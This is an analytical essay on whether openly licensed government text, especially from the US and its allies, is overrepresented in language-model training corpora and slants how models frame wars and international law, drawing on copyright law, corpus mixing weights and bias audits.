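# Openly licensed government text in training data and how language models frame geopolitics

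## The claim and the terms it rests on

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from large collections of text. Governments supply some of that text, including statutes, court rulings, patents, parliamentary debates and diplomatic letters. Some governments let anyone copy and reuse what they publish, and in the United States, text that federal employees write as part of their job has no copyright. These facts underlie the claim that publications by the US and its allies are overrepresented in the training collections relative to other states' output, and that models therefore describe wars and apply international law with an American or allied bias.

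A user might ask a chatbot whether the American air strikes on Iran of 22 June 2025 were lawful. Both governments have published full answers. In the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025* (2025), the American chargé d'affaires told the Security Council that US forces had exercised "the inherent right of collective self-defence" with a "precision air strike" on three nuclear sites, and called the action "necessary and proportionate". In Iran's Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 30 June 2025* (2025), Iran's ambassador replied that the attack was "a clear act of aggression". The ambassador cited Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which bans force against another state's territory, and argued that Article 51, the self-defence clause, applies "only if an armed attack occurs".

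The two governments disagree about more than wording. Washington counts Iran's missile launches against Israel in 2024 and militia attacks on US troops as armed attacks; Tehran denies that either country had suffered an armed attack by Iran. The Iranian ambassador relies on two judgments of the International Court of Justice and gives a figure of 935 civilian dead from the twelve-day war. The American letter contains neither the case law nor a casualty count. These are differences in framing, which is the choice of words, facts, legal standards and attributions of responsibility used to describe an event. A chatbot answer that opens with "self-defence" and then weighs whether the force was proportionate could be true in every sentence and still skip the question Iran wanted to ask first, which is whether there was an attack to defend against.

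Some legal terms imply a government's position. Under the "unwilling or unable" standard, a state may strike an armed group on foreign soil when the government there will not or cannot stop the group. *The International Law Implications of Emerging Terminology for AI* (2025), a policy note from the Dutch think tank HCSS, lists this among the terms that came out of states' counterterrorism policies after 9/11 and were meant to reshape the law on force. Brunnée and Toope, in *Self-Defence Against Non-State Actors*, describe the standard's backers as a few mainly Western states and conclude that they have failed to win consistent, widespread support. A model that presents the standard as settled law repeats its backers' position, perhaps only because the phrase is common in its training text.

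One American-sounding answer proves little, because slant means a consistent difference in framing that favours one state over another in comparable cases. Measuring it therefore takes at least two cases. *Poli-Bias* (2026), an audit of how models treat international conflicts, uses minimal pairs, which describe the same cross-border strike with only the country names swapped. It then asks the model to classify the act under the Rome Statute (the treaty behind the International Criminal Court) and humanitarian law. If the classification changes with the names, the facts in the scenario cannot explain the change. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) rejects identical treatment as the standard because states do behave differently, and defines bias as the gap between a country's actual characteristics and the model's picture of it. That definition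 works for something like military spending but is hard to apply to the lawfulness of a strike, where the correct answer is itself disputed. Swapping names seems the better test there, although a model may still draw on real history that the scenario leaves out.

### Four links

The claim runs together four propositions, and each could fail on its own.

1. Reuse: some governments' text is easier to collect and republish than others'.
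2. Share: because of that, it makes up a larger part of training collections.
3. Influence: the larger part changes what models write about conflicts and law.
4. Remedy: changing the collection would change the writing back.

No known study follows US or allied text through all four links. The evidence is piecemeal, and evidence for one link is often irrelevant to the next.

The evidence on reuse is mostly legal and comes from statutes, licences and website terms. It also matters in practice whether a government offers its documents in bulk and in a machine-readable format.

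Share can be measured by counting text, but choosing a baseline is difficult. A corpus, the whole collection of text on which developers train a model, overrepresents a government only relative to some baseline. The US has about 4% of the world's people, so almost any English corpus will overrepresent its government relative to population. The same corpus might not overrepresent it relative to how much each government publishes. An international lawyer might prefer to use the number of states as the baseline, since customary law rests on the general practice of nearly two hundred states, including those that put little online.

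The "because" in the share link also needs evidence. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Common Pile v0.1* that most developers take their text from the public web, including copyrighted pages. A government's licence may matter little to a corpus built that way. It matters most for collections like their eight-terabyte Common Pile, which admits only openly licensed text, meaning text, including public domain works, that anyone may use, change and share for any purpose.

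Companies rarely publish the corpora behind commercial models, so researchers look for signs of memorisation instead. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave several commercial models the first ten words of twenty-word phrases distinctive of Chinese state media. The models supplied the remaining ten words between 3% and almost 10% of the time. Solomon Messing, a co-author, has since found that newer models do so at substantially higher rates. Such a test is good evidence that the corpus included the phrases, but it doesn't measure how much of the corpus came from state media.

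Influence is the hardest link to establish. An audit can show that a finished model has a slant, but an American tilt has several possible sources. The web corpus C4 leans heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and US news, according to the review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), and newspapers could produce a national tilt without government documents. Better evidence comes from training the same model on corpora that differ in one component. Waight and colleagues did roughly this with an open model and news scripted by the Chinese state. After training on 6,400 documents, the model, when prompted in Chinese, gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80% of the time. This result concerns scripted news, and statutes or diplomatic letters may not have the same effect.

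Some papers define geopolitical bias in a way that assumes it comes from the training data. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) defines it as a tendency to favour perspectives based on the dominant narratives in that data, which excludes bias from any other source. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) disputes this assumption and attributes geopolitical bias to the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. If this holds generally, even a complete count of the government text in the training data would explain little of the bias.

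Testing the remedy means altering a corpus, training a model on it and repeating the audit. Even if government text does influence how a model frames geopolitics, the remedy could fail, because later training may outweigh the change and text added from other governments brings their framing with it. The remedy could also work when the slant came from another source, since the added text might still offset it.

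### From collected text to training tokens

Developers build an assistant in two broad stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest, a model learns to predict the next token of the corpus. A token is the unit developers use to count training text, about four characters of English. Given "The strike on Natanz was an act of", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that came next in the text more likely. The influence link depends on this mechanism, because if most passages with that kind of opening come from one government's papers, the model learns to assign a higher probability to the word that government uses next.

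Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, using example answers and ratings of the model's own attempts. Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, but it directly affects the assistant's tone, how much it hedges and what it refuses to judge. Many assistants also search the web while they answer, so official wording can come from a page the system has just fetched. Auditors who want to study the effects of training therefore have to turn search off.

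After collecting text, developers decide how often each source will appear in pretraining. For example, suppose a developer collects 100 billion tokens from three sources and plans to train a model on the same number of tokens.

| Source | Collected (billion tokens) | Share of collected text | Passes in training | Training tokens (billion) | Mixing weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government archive | 10 | 10% | 0.2 | 2 | 2% |
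| Web pages | 82 | 82% | 1 | 82 | 82% |
| Encyclopedia | 8 | 8% | 2 | 16 | 16% |

A source's mixing weight is its share of the training tokens, calculated by multiplying its size by its number of passes and dividing by the sum of that product over all sources. The archive is larger than the encyclopedia on disk, but the encyclopedia supplies eight times as many training tokens.

Developers deliberately adjust how much each source contributes to training. Kandpal and colleagues trained a separate small model on each of their larger sources, tested it on general knowledge and common sense, and found that a source's size was a poor guide to its quality. They then cut US patents from over a third of the filtered text to about 4% of the training tokens. A source's size in gigabytes can therefore greatly overstate or understate a model's exposure to it.

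### Government text, state media and independent news

Government text means text that a state's legislature, executive, courts or agencies publish. It excludes news outlets that the state owns or directs. State-coordinated media means news that a state scripts or curates, whoever owns the outlet that prints it. Waight and colleagues chose that term over "propaganda", which people often use to attack media they oppose. Their Chinese material includes scripted articles that commercial newspapers ran on the central government's orders. Independent news outlets choose for themselves what to print, but much of what they print repeats official statements.

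The categories are easy to confuse because the same sentences appear in more than one of them. On 28 February 2026 the US began a larger campaign against Iran. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026* (2026) presented it as a stage in an "ongoing international armed conflict", and the State Department's legal adviser used the same phrase in *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). Both documents are government text, and the phrase matters legally because a government that is already in a conflict can argue that it need not point to a new armed attack.

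*Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) reproduces a commentary in which Xinhua, China's state news agency, wrote that the killing of Iran's supreme leader violated the basic principles of the UN Charter. The commentary is state-coordinated media. It reads like a legal argument, though no ministry signed it.

The State Department posted its legal statement on its website without sending it to the press, but other sites quoted or reprinted it. The Indian news site ThePrint quoted it at length and added Iran's denial that it seeks nuclear weapons. Just Security, a law and policy forum, quoted the core argument and called it "legally unpersuasive and analytically confused". The Jewish Virtual Library, an online encyclopedia, reprinted the statement. A crawl that picked up all four pages would contain the adviser's words four times, once on a government site and once inside a rebuttal.

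Iran's wording also spreads through news reports. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn took its report of Iran's protest to the UN from Al Jazeera, which got it from Tasnim, a semi-official Iranian agency. Dawn quotes Iran as calling the American justification a "blatant distortion" of international law, while the UN's English text has "gross distortion". The difference probably comes from translation, and a search for exact phrases would miss the connection. Tasnim is also one of the twenty openly licensed news sites in the Common Pile, so a collection limited to openly licensed text can still include material from America's adversaries.

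This copying makes web addresses a weak guide to where a framing began. Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of a large open web corpus for documents that shared long runs of words with state-coordinated media. Only 12% of the matches were on known government or news domains, so counting or deleting documents from those domains would have missed most of the material.

### Why total volume is a poor guide

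Most government text has nothing to do with geopolitics. The American sources in the Common Pile are largely patents, court decisions, proposed regulations and budget reports. A patent on a pump valve may teach a model some technical English, but it doesn't discuss Article 51. Some congressional hearings and British parliamentary debates do deal with wars, but these two sources are a small part of the pile.

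A source's share of the text on a given subject matters more than its mixing weight. The invented archive supplies 2 billion of the 100 billion training tokens, a mixing weight of 2%. If 0.5% of the archive (10 million tokens) and 0.05% of everything else (49 million tokens) concern the lawfulness of using force, the archive supplies 10 of the 59 million tokens on that subject, or 17%. If the archive contained only patents, its share of the subject would be zero, but its mixing weight would still be 2%.

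Waight and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents they searched matched state-coordinated media. The rate was higher among documents that named political leaders and institutions, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the keyword.

The same reasoning can count against the claim about US text. In *Large Language Models and International Law*, Deeks and Hollis (2025) suspect that models' legal answers depend more on how much text there is than on who wrote it. They worry that on human rights law, NGO reports and scholarship may already outweigh states' own statements because they are more plentiful, although states' views formally count for far more. They say they lack the data to prove it. If they are right, the views of governments, including the US government, could carry too little weight on some legal questions even in a corpus full of government patents.

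## Which governments' publications may be freely reused

The American federal government's publications appear to be the most freely reusable. Section 105 of the US Copyright Act, printed with its legislative history in GovInfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, denies copyright to "any work of the United States Government", meaning anything that a federal officer or employee prepares as part of the job. Nobody has to ask permission or credit the author. For example, a State Department lawyer's defence of an air strike has no US copyright, even if the department never publishes it.

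Whether a federal publication may be freely reused depends on who wrote it, and agencies publish many texts that their own staff did not write. When an agency pays a contractor or a university for a study, Congress lets the agency decide whether the writer may keep the copyright. This matters for writing about war because the Pentagon buys much of its analysis from outside institutes. Section 105 of the Copyright Act does not cover state governments, but the Supreme Court held in 2020 that nobody can own the copyright in what legislators and judges write in their official roles.

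Congress added another exception in 2019. Civilian teachers at the military academies and war colleges now own the copyright in what they write for scholarly presses and journals. This includes faculty at the Naval War College, who write a good deal about the law of armed conflict, so some of the most detailed American work on when force is lawful cannot be reused as freely as an ordinary government report.

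Section 105 also has no effect abroad. The House of Representatives' report on the 1976 act found no good reason to give up protection for American government works in other countries. Under the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, the law of the country where someone claims protection determines whether a work is protected, regardless of the law in the work's home country. On paper, then, a developer in Paris can't rely on section 105. The House report added that most other governments' works were under copyright. Several of those governments have since issued licences that permit most reuse.

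### Britain and the European Union

Unlike the American government, the British state owns the copyright in its works, but its default licence makes them nearly as free to reuse. Crown copyright covers what officers or servants of the Crown make in the course of their duties, which is close to the American definition of a government work. The National Archives' *UK Government Licensing Framework* makes the Open Government Licence the default for Crown bodies. Under the terms in the National Archives' *Open Government Licence for public sector information*, anyone in the world may copy, adapt and sell the material without paying a fee, provided they credit the source. The licence excludes personal data, unreleased documents and third-party material. It is compatible with CC BY 4.0, the Creative Commons licence that requires little more than credit. According to UK Parliament's *Parliamentary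 Copyright*, an equivalent Open Parliament Licence covers material from both Houses.

Court judgments are harder to use. The National Archives' *Open Justice Licence v2.0* lets a company put judgments into a commercial product but excludes "computational analysis", which includes indexing by search engines. The Archives' *When you need permission* lists AI training among the uses that need a separate licence. Applying is free, but the Archives assess each application. A developer could still try to rely on exceptions in copyright law, which the licence does not affect.

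The *Commission Decision of 12 December 2011 on the reuse of Commission documents* opened the European Commission's documents to commercial and non-commercial reuse, in principle free of charge and without an application. It allows the Commission to require that reusers acknowledge the source and do not distort a document's original meaning or message. It's unclear how a language model that blends thousands of documents would meet the condition on distortion. In February 2019 the Commission adopted CC BY 4.0 as its default licence, and its *Legal notice* applies that licence to EU-owned content on the Union's main website.

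The governments of EU member states follow the Open Data Directive and aren't bound by the 2011 decision. COMMUNIA's *What the Digital Omnibus means for Open Data* (2026) summarises the directive as requiring non-discriminatory conditions, letting public bodies recover only marginal costs, and encouraging standard licences without imposing one. So no single rule covers "allied government text", and a French ministry may set terms that the Commission would not.

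A pending reform could widen these differences. The Digital Omnibus, a proposal to simplify EU data law, would fold the directive into another act and let public bodies set special licence terms and higher charges for "very large enterprises". The companies that train the largest models are obvious candidates for these terms. COMMUNIA, which campaigns for the public domain, expects many public bodies to drop open licences as a result of the reform. The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a negotiating draft for June 2026, still provided for the directive's repeal.

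### China, Russia, India and the United Nations

The Berne Convention lets each country decide whether to protect "official texts of a legislative, administrative and legal nature" and their official translations. China and Russia both chose not to protect them. Article 5 of the National People's Congress' *Copyright Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) exempts laws, regulations, the decisions and orders of state organs, and other documents of a legislative, administrative or judicial nature. Article 1259 of Russia's Civil Code, available in English in The Russia Program's *Archival Law*, exempts much the same documents, plus the official documents of international organisations. China and Russia are as permissive with court rulings as the United States, and more permissive than Britain is towards AI developers.

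Governments mostly justify their wars in texts such as speeches, press briefings, white papers and letters to the Security Council. In the US, Section 105 exempts all of these from copyright if federal employees wrote them. In China, a foreign ministry statement is free to reuse if it counts as a document of an "administrative nature", a phrase that Article 5 doesn't define. A cautious developer would probably leave such statements out of the training data.

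The Kremlin publishes its website's content under CC BY 4.0, the same licence the European Commission uses, so Vladimir Putin's speeches on Ukraine are about as free to reuse as the Commission's press releases.

India is stricter, and its government holds copyright in its works for sixty years. The Copyright Act lets anyone reproduce court judgments, and official reports that have gone before the legislature, unless the authorities forbid it. It lets people reprint a statute only with commentary or other original matter, which rules out a plain collection of Indian acts. India also has an open licence for government data, but datasets contain little prose.

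The United Nations' website terms allow personal, non-commercial copying and forbid redistribution, so the site as a whole isn't openly licensed. But the UN generally claims no copyright in its official documents, including letters that states ask it to circulate. The American and Iranian letters about the June 2025 strikes both reached the Security Council this way, so copyright gives neither government's account an advantage among UN documents.

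Iranian text may be easier for an American developer to use than British text. Iran has long stayed outside the Berne Convention and has no copyright treaty with the United States, so American copyright generally doesn't protect what Iranians first publish in Iran. Some Iranian outlets, such as Tasnim, also publish under open licences.

State-funded news follows different rules from official documents. China's copyright law does not protect "mere information about facts or happenings", and Russia's does not protect purely informational reports, but both normally protect a full article with its own wording. Article 18 of the Chinese law gives news agencies the rights in their employees' work, except the right to a byline. Article 24 lets other newspapers and broadcasters republish articles on current political events unless the owner objects. This makes a lot of copying between Chinese news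 sites lawful, but a company collecting training text is neither a newspaper nor a broadcaster.

| Publisher | Laws and rulings | Reports and speeches | State-funded news |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US federal government | No US copyright | No US copyright if employees wrote them | Voice of America: public domain |
| United Kingdom | Statutes: open licence; judgments: separate licence for AI training | Open licence | BBC: copyright |
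| European Commission | EU legislation: free reuse with credit | CC BY 4.0 by default | No comparable outlet |
| China | Exempt | Exempt if "administrative"; otherwise unclear | Xinhua: copyright |
| Russia | Exempt | Official documents exempt; Kremlin website CC BY 4.0 | Bare news items exempt; articles under copyright |
| India | Judgments mostly free; statutes only with added matter | Reports put before the legislature mostly free; the rest under copyright | Copyright |
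| United Nations | Official documents: generally no copyright claimed | Other website text: non-commercial use only | UN News: non-commercial use only |

Most of the variation is in the two right-hand columns. There is very little evidence that copyright law favours American statutes over Chinese ones.

### Voice of America

American law differs most from other countries' laws in how it treats news. The journalists at Voice of America, which the US government founded in 1942, are federal employees. *Multilingual Open Text Release 1* (Palen-Michel, Kim and Lignos, 2022) gives two grounds for treating the broadcaster's articles as public domain: section 105, and its terms of use, which put everything it produces in the public domain. The terms of use are useful because section 105 may not cover a freelancer's report. The corpus holds 2.8 million articles and about a million captions and other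 snippets, in 44 languages, published from 2001 to 1 May 2022.

Voice of America is state-owned news, so it isn't government text in the strict sense, and whether it belongs with state-coordinated media depends on its independence. Palen-Michel and colleagues cite a 1994 law that bars US officials from interfering in the outlet's reporting and a journalistic code that requires balance. They infer from these rules that a corpus of its articles should have biases similar to those of other newswires, but they didn't measure how the articles frame events.

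Two features of the corpus suggest that it differs from an ordinary newswire. First, Voice of America also ran stories from the Associated Press, Agence France-Presse and Reuters, which Palen-Michel and colleagues filtered out because those agencies hold the copyright. The filter was legally necessary, but it raised the share of text written by US government employees. Second, the corpus includes the broadcaster's Editorials site. Voice of America labels its editorials as reflecting the views of the US government, so the 1994 law does not make them independent. They may be the text in the corpus most relevant to the claim about framing, because they are short, readable arguments for Washington's position. Palen-Michel and colleagues give no separate count of them.

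*SILO Language Models* (Min, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Open License Corpus, a collection for training models on text with little legal risk, which includes the English part of the Voice of America collection. That part makes up 0.2 billion of the corpus's 228 billion tokens, or about 0.1%. The only other source in the news category, Wikinews, added 0.01 billion, so Voice of America supplied about 95% of the labelled news. It was the only news source in the public-domain portion, on which Min and colleagues trained a separate model. They attribute the corpus's limited coverage of fields like news and books to a shortage of permissively licensed text. Filtering by licence can therefore make one government's broadcaster the source of most text on a subject, even when the developer has no interest in that government's views.

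The effect could be larger in languages with little other free text. Palen-Michel and colleagues compared their corpus with Wikipedia, a standard source of multilingual text, and found that theirs had more characters in 13 languages. The ratio was about ten to one for Lao and about fifty to one for Tigrinya, which is spoken in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, but the totals for Hausa were almost equal. The comparison sometimes overstates the difference. For example, it shows no Wikipedia text for Dari, but Dari is the Afghan variety of Persian, which has a large Wikipedia.

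Other broadcasters don't fill the gap with free text. Western state-funded outlets are prominent among the African-language news sources listed in *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025), which counts 11 languages for Voice of America, 10 for the BBC and 3 for Deutsche Welle, the German broadcaster. Voice of Nigeria publishes in four Nigerian languages. Of the three Western outlets, only Voice of America puts its text in the public domain, so a developer who uses only free text keeps the American coverage but loses the British and German.

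For a war like the one in Tigray, which began in 2020, much of the free news text in the local language could therefore come from an American broadcaster. That may not shape a model's answers, because the whole Tigrinya collection is under eight million characters and a multilingual model may learn about the war mostly from English text. The supply of new articles has also become less certain since March 2025, when the Trump administration put nearly all of Voice of America's staff on leave, but the articles already in circulation remain free to copy.

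### Permission and practical access

A developer with permission to copy government documents still has to obtain them, and American agencies make this easier. GovInfo, the federal publishing office's website, has an interface through which software can request documents. For the Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues collected every plain-text document it offered, along with the plain-text files on Regulations.gov, where federal agencies post proposed rules. They would not have included documents that exist only as scans, even if those documents could be freely reused.

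Government text can be free to reuse and still be missing from a training dataset, as some British parliamentary debates are. Parliament's licence covers both Houses, but the Common Pile has Commons debates from 1918 onwards and Lords debates only from 1999. The eighty-year gap is due not to the licence but to the coverage of Kandpal and colleagues' source, ParlParse, a project that converts the official record into structured text.

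Official text is harder to access in some of the states whose laws appear to allow free reuse. China's judgments are exempt from copyright, but the national judgment database has required users to register with a phone number since 2020, and courts have posted far fewer rulings since 2021. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, several Russian government sites, including the defence ministry's, began blocking visitors with foreign IP addresses. A crawler in an American data centre would have collected an error message from them. Nobody seems to have measured how much official text such barriers have kept out of training corpora.

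Software also has trouble recognising text that is free by statute. To find openly licensed web pages, Kandpal and colleagues searched for Creative Commons markers and then checked the thousand largest domains by hand. Kremlin transcripts have such a marker, but Chinese regulations normally don't, because the exemption is in the copyright law and not on the page. For example, Article 5 of China's copyright law exempts official translations of laws, but the web page with the official English translation of that law ends with "All Rights Reserved". A careful collector who trusted the notice would discard a text that anyone may copy. American federal pages often lack Creative Commons markers too, but developers know section 105 well and add American sources by name.

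Language further limits what a mainly English corpus can include. Chinese and Russian law both allow free reuse of official translations, but governments translate only a fraction of what they publish. The European Commission's decision covers documents in their existing formats and languages, machine-readable where possible, and does not require converting or translating them.

Copyright law may still be the main factor, because text that is free to reuse attracts people who build bulk archives, and developers download those archives. The Common Pile's American court decisions come largely from the Caselaw Access Project, for which Harvard's law library scanned some 40 million pages. The library would have been slower to give away the scans if the courts had owned the opinions. Some of the apparently better access in the United States is probably a delayed effect of its copyright rules.

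For laws, reports and speeches, access and developers' choices seem to explain more than copyright does about why some states have more text in openly licensed training data than others. For news, copyright seems to explain more. The Common Pile's dedicated government and legal sources are all American or British. The European Commission publishes in English under CC BY 4.0, and the Kremlin posts English translations of many speeches under the same licence, but neither is among those sources, though some of their pages may have come in through the general web crawl. Copyright and language would both have allowed a dedicated collection, so it is more likely that nobody had prepared one for download or thought to ask for one.

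## Government text in openly licensed corpora

The share of government text is easiest to check in openly licensed corpora, because their builders publish lists of sources, usually with sizes. But the same official documents can make up 43% of a corpus or 2% of it, depending on when they are counted and whether patents are included. Whether either figure means a government is overrepresented depends on the baseline used for comparison.

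### The Common Pile before and after weighting

Five of the Common Pile's sources are dedicated to official text. Four are American: patents, court decisions, Regulations.gov, and the Government Publishing Office (GPO), whose documents include congressional hearings. The fifth is Hansard, the record of debates in the British Parliament and the devolved legislatures. Kandpal and colleagues give the size of each source as collected, after filtering, and in the mixture they used to train their models.

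| Source | Collected (GB) | After filtering (GB) | Passes in training | Training tokens (billion) | Mixing weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US patents | 1,003 | 661 | 0.25 | 41.3 | 4.1% |
| US court decisions | 78 | 77 | 1 | 19.4 | 1.9% |
| US Government Publishing Office | 75 | 36 | 0.25 | 2.3 | 0.2% |
| Regulations.gov | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7.6 | 0.8% |
| UK Hansard | 10 | 10 | 6 | 14.4 | 1.4% |
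| All five | 1,172 (15.5% of corpus) | 789 (42.9%) | | 85.0 | 8.5% |
| All except patents | 169 (2.2%) | 128 (7.0%) | | 43.7 | 4.4% |

Filtering nearly tripled the government share because it removed about 95% of the source code, which had been almost two thirds of the collection, but only a third of the government text. The mixing weights then cut the share to 8.5%, mainly because the developers used only a quarter of the patents.

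Since patents have so little to do with geopolitics, the most informative figure in the table is the mixing weight without them, 4.4%. Even that overstates the share of text relevant to geopolitics, because court decisions supply 44% of the remaining tokens and most American court cases are domestic disputes.

The weights reverse the balance between the two countries. The GPO's text is almost four times the size of Hansard on disk, but Hansard supplies six times as many training tokens. A page of parliamentary debate therefore counts about 24 times as much as a page from the GPO.

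Hansard's high weight seems to come from its small size and probably has little to do with the quality of British debate. Kandpal and colleagues trained a test model on a source only if their test budget of 28 billion tokens amounted to fewer than four passes through it. The GPO's text, at about 9 billion tokens, was large enough to test. They gave it a quarter of a pass, presumably because the model trained on it scored poorly. Hansard, at about 2.4 billion tokens, would have needed nearly twelve passes, so it was too small to test. The developers assumed that their small sources were of high quality and gave them six passes each.

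Parliament's debates on the Suez crisis, the Falklands and Iraq all fall within the period that the Common Pile covers. Congressional committees held hearings on many of the same wars, but their transcripts are only part of the GPO's 2.3 billion tokens. A model's training data from this mixture may well contain more British than American argument about when to use force. Nobody has counted the passages on war in either source, so this is a guess, but it is a reason not to assume that American official text dominates.

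The five official sources are also absent from the last 38 billion tokens of training, which Kandpal and colleagues call the "cool-down". In this stage they used only text they considered high-quality, mostly encyclopedias, research papers, open-access books, code and web pages, and steadily reduced the size of each adjustment to the model. The government share over the whole run is therefore closer to 8.2%. Developers tend to save their best text for last because they expect it to have a disproportionate effect there. If they're right, even 8.2% overstates the influence of official text on the finished model.

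Another of their training runs used far more official text at the start. Patents made up 67% of the text in the first third of the run, and GPO documents made up nearly 4%. By the end, government text was about a quarter of all the text used to train the model, roughly three times the share in a comparison run that used the main mixture throughout. The two models' average scores on standard tests were almost identical (53.5 and 53.8). Those tests cover general knowledge, common sense and coding, so they would hardly detect a change in how a model describes a war.

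### Baselines for overrepresentation

Because the claim compares governments with each other, the shares below are of official text, not the whole corpus. Excluding patents, American sources supply 67% of the official tokens in the Common Pile's mixture and British sources supply 33%. The table divides each government's share by the share expected under each baseline, so a result above 1 means that the government is overrepresented. The figures for native speakers are rough.

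| Baseline | US share expected | US result | UK share expected | UK result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal share for each UN member | 0.5% | 130 | 0.5% | 64 |
| World population | 4.2% | 16 | 0.85% | 39 |
| Native speakers of English | about 60% | 1.1 | about 15% | 2.2 |
| Official text collected | 94% | 0.7 | 6% | 5.6 |
| Official documents on a given conflict | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

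Depending on the baseline, the American result ranges from 130 times too much to about 30% too little. None of the baselines is simply wrong, because they suit different questions.

Equal shares for each country make some sense for international law, but no corpus could meet them, since Tuvalu's government has written far less than the US government. Population is a more natural measure of how much each government should be represented. By that standard, China and India together should supply more than a third of the official text.

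The American share looks about right if the baseline is the number of native English speakers in each country. That baseline is reasonable for a corpus that is English by design, but it favours the United States more than any other baseline that counts people. If second-language speakers are included, the expected American share drops to roughly a fifth, and India and Nigeria should have substantial shares.

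A count of everything each government publishes would help show whether collectors favour some governments over others that publish just as much, but no such count seems to exist. The table instead uses the volume that Kandpal and colleagues collected as its baseline, which is a poor substitute because it already reflects their choice of sources. Comparison with this baseline does show that their weights moved the balance away from American text and towards British text.

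The most relevant baseline for framing is the set of official documents about a particular conflict, such as the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Congress and Parliament both discussed the invasion at length, and the Common Pile has a dedicated source for each legislature. Iraq's government put its case in letters to the Security Council, but the Common Pile has no dedicated source for UN documents. If the two sides of a war should have roughly equal space, the corpus falls far short, and a count of all official text would not show this imbalance. Counting the documents by conflict would be laborious but possible, since anyone can download the corpus.

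China, Russia, India and Iran have no dedicated official source in the Common Pile, so they are underrepresented by any baseline that would give them one. The claim about the US and its allies as a group therefore holds for this corpus, at least for dedicated sources, but the claim about the US alone depends on the baseline.

### How other governments' text gets in

Text from a government without a dedicated source can still enter the corpus by other routes. The Common Pile's few hundred datasets for training models on specific tasks include a small question-and-answer dataset based on the Canadian parliament's records. The corpus also includes the English Wikisource, an online library where volunteers post treaties, statutes and speeches from many countries. These routes probably add only a small amount of government text.

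The web component could matter much more. Kandpal and colleagues kept pages with a Creative Commons marker from 52 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and then approved 537 domains by hand. This component supplies 87 billion training tokens, slightly more than the five official sources together, and makes up 12% of the cool-down. Their paper doesn't name the approved domains, so readers can't tell from it whether any belong to governments.

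There is reason to expect some government sites in this component. The search for markers favours the European Commission and the Kremlin, which use Creative Commons licences, over American and British official sites, which mostly don't. But the reviewers approved a domain only if the licence covered all of its text, and many official sites make exceptions for third-party material. If such sites were approved, this component would contain text from a different set of governments than the dedicated sources do. Someone with the list of domains could check for them in about an afternoon.

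The developers ran an automatic filter on most sources, including the web pages, the news and Hansard, to remove text that wasn't in English. It has probably removed Hansard debates that members of the Welsh parliament held in Welsh. A Kremlin transcript in Russian would fail the filter even on an approved domain, but the English translation could pass.

The news component shows most clearly that open licensing admits more than friendly sources. Its twenty sites include Iran's Tasnim; Meduza, a Russian exile outlet that Moscow has banned; Propastop, an Estonian site that tracks Russian propaganda; and Agenzia Fides, the Vatican's missionary news service. Neither Voice of America nor any other large Western broadcaster is on the list. The corpus's American tilt is not apparent from this list alone.

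After filtering, however, all twenty sites together come to only a quarter of a gigabyte, or 0.04% of the main mixture. Kandpal and colleagues give no figures for individual sites, so Tasnim's share is unknown. Each news article that survived the filters, including any from Tasnim, went through training about eight times (six in the main stage and two in the cool-down), while about three quarters of the GPO's text was never used. Tasnim also writes constantly about Iran's conflicts with Israel and the United States, whereas most GPO documents concern other subjects, so Tasnim could rival the GPO on those conflicts in this corpus. Although Tasnim is close to the state, its articles are news, so they don't fill the gap left by missing Iranian government text.

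Openly licensed corpora can include Tasnim's articles because its licence permits reuse, but they leave out articles from state outlets with more restrictive terms. The *Open Korean Historical Corpus* (2025), a collection of Korean texts from 19 sources, lists 170,472 documents from KCNA, North Korea's state news agency. KCNA reserves all rights, so the corpus gives only the documents' titles, dates and links, not their text.

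### Corpora built in Europe

Corpora from other countries contain a quite different mix of governments' text. The largest comes from the Paris company Pleias, whose researchers describe it in *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025). The corpus contains about 2 trillion tokens in many languages, including 407 billion in a collection called Open Government.

| Publisher | Tokens (billion) | Share of Open Government | Share without patent office |
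| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US patent office | 200.5 | 49% | |
| Other US sources | 46.1 | 11% | 22% |
| EU institutions | 104.4 | 26% | 51% |
| France | 34.4 | 8% | 17% |
| WTO, UN and OECD | 5.4 | 1% | 3% |
| Not itemised | 16.2 | 4% | 8% |

The United States supplies about 61% of the collection, but 22% when patent-office documents are excluded. EU and French sources then supply three times as much. Some of the remaining text isn't really government writing either. The American total includes nearly 10 billion tokens of annual reports that companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the French total includes a similar amount from the country's market regulator. Excluding both slightly widens the European lead.

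This lead partly reflects translation. The EU publishes its laws in up to 24 languages, so one regulation can appear in the corpus many times. The English versions may matter most for questions asked in English, and Langlais and colleagues do not say how many of the EU tokens are in English. American official text is nearly all in English, so the EU's lead must be smaller in English, and the US could even be ahead.

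Translation also makes language a poor guide to which government wrote a text. Open Government contains documents in Persian, Russian, Arabic and Tigrinya, but many of them come from the EU's publications office. Counting all the Persian documents as Iranian would therefore attribute EU text to Iran. The collection has no dedicated source from Iran, Russia, China or India.

Those governments are most likely to appear in the 1.8 billion tokens from the UN Digital Library, which include states' letters to the Security Council as well as resolutions and reports, in the UN's six official languages. This may be the collection's most useful source on disputes about the use of force, because both sides of a conflict write to the Council in a similar form. It makes up less than 1% of the government text outside patents.

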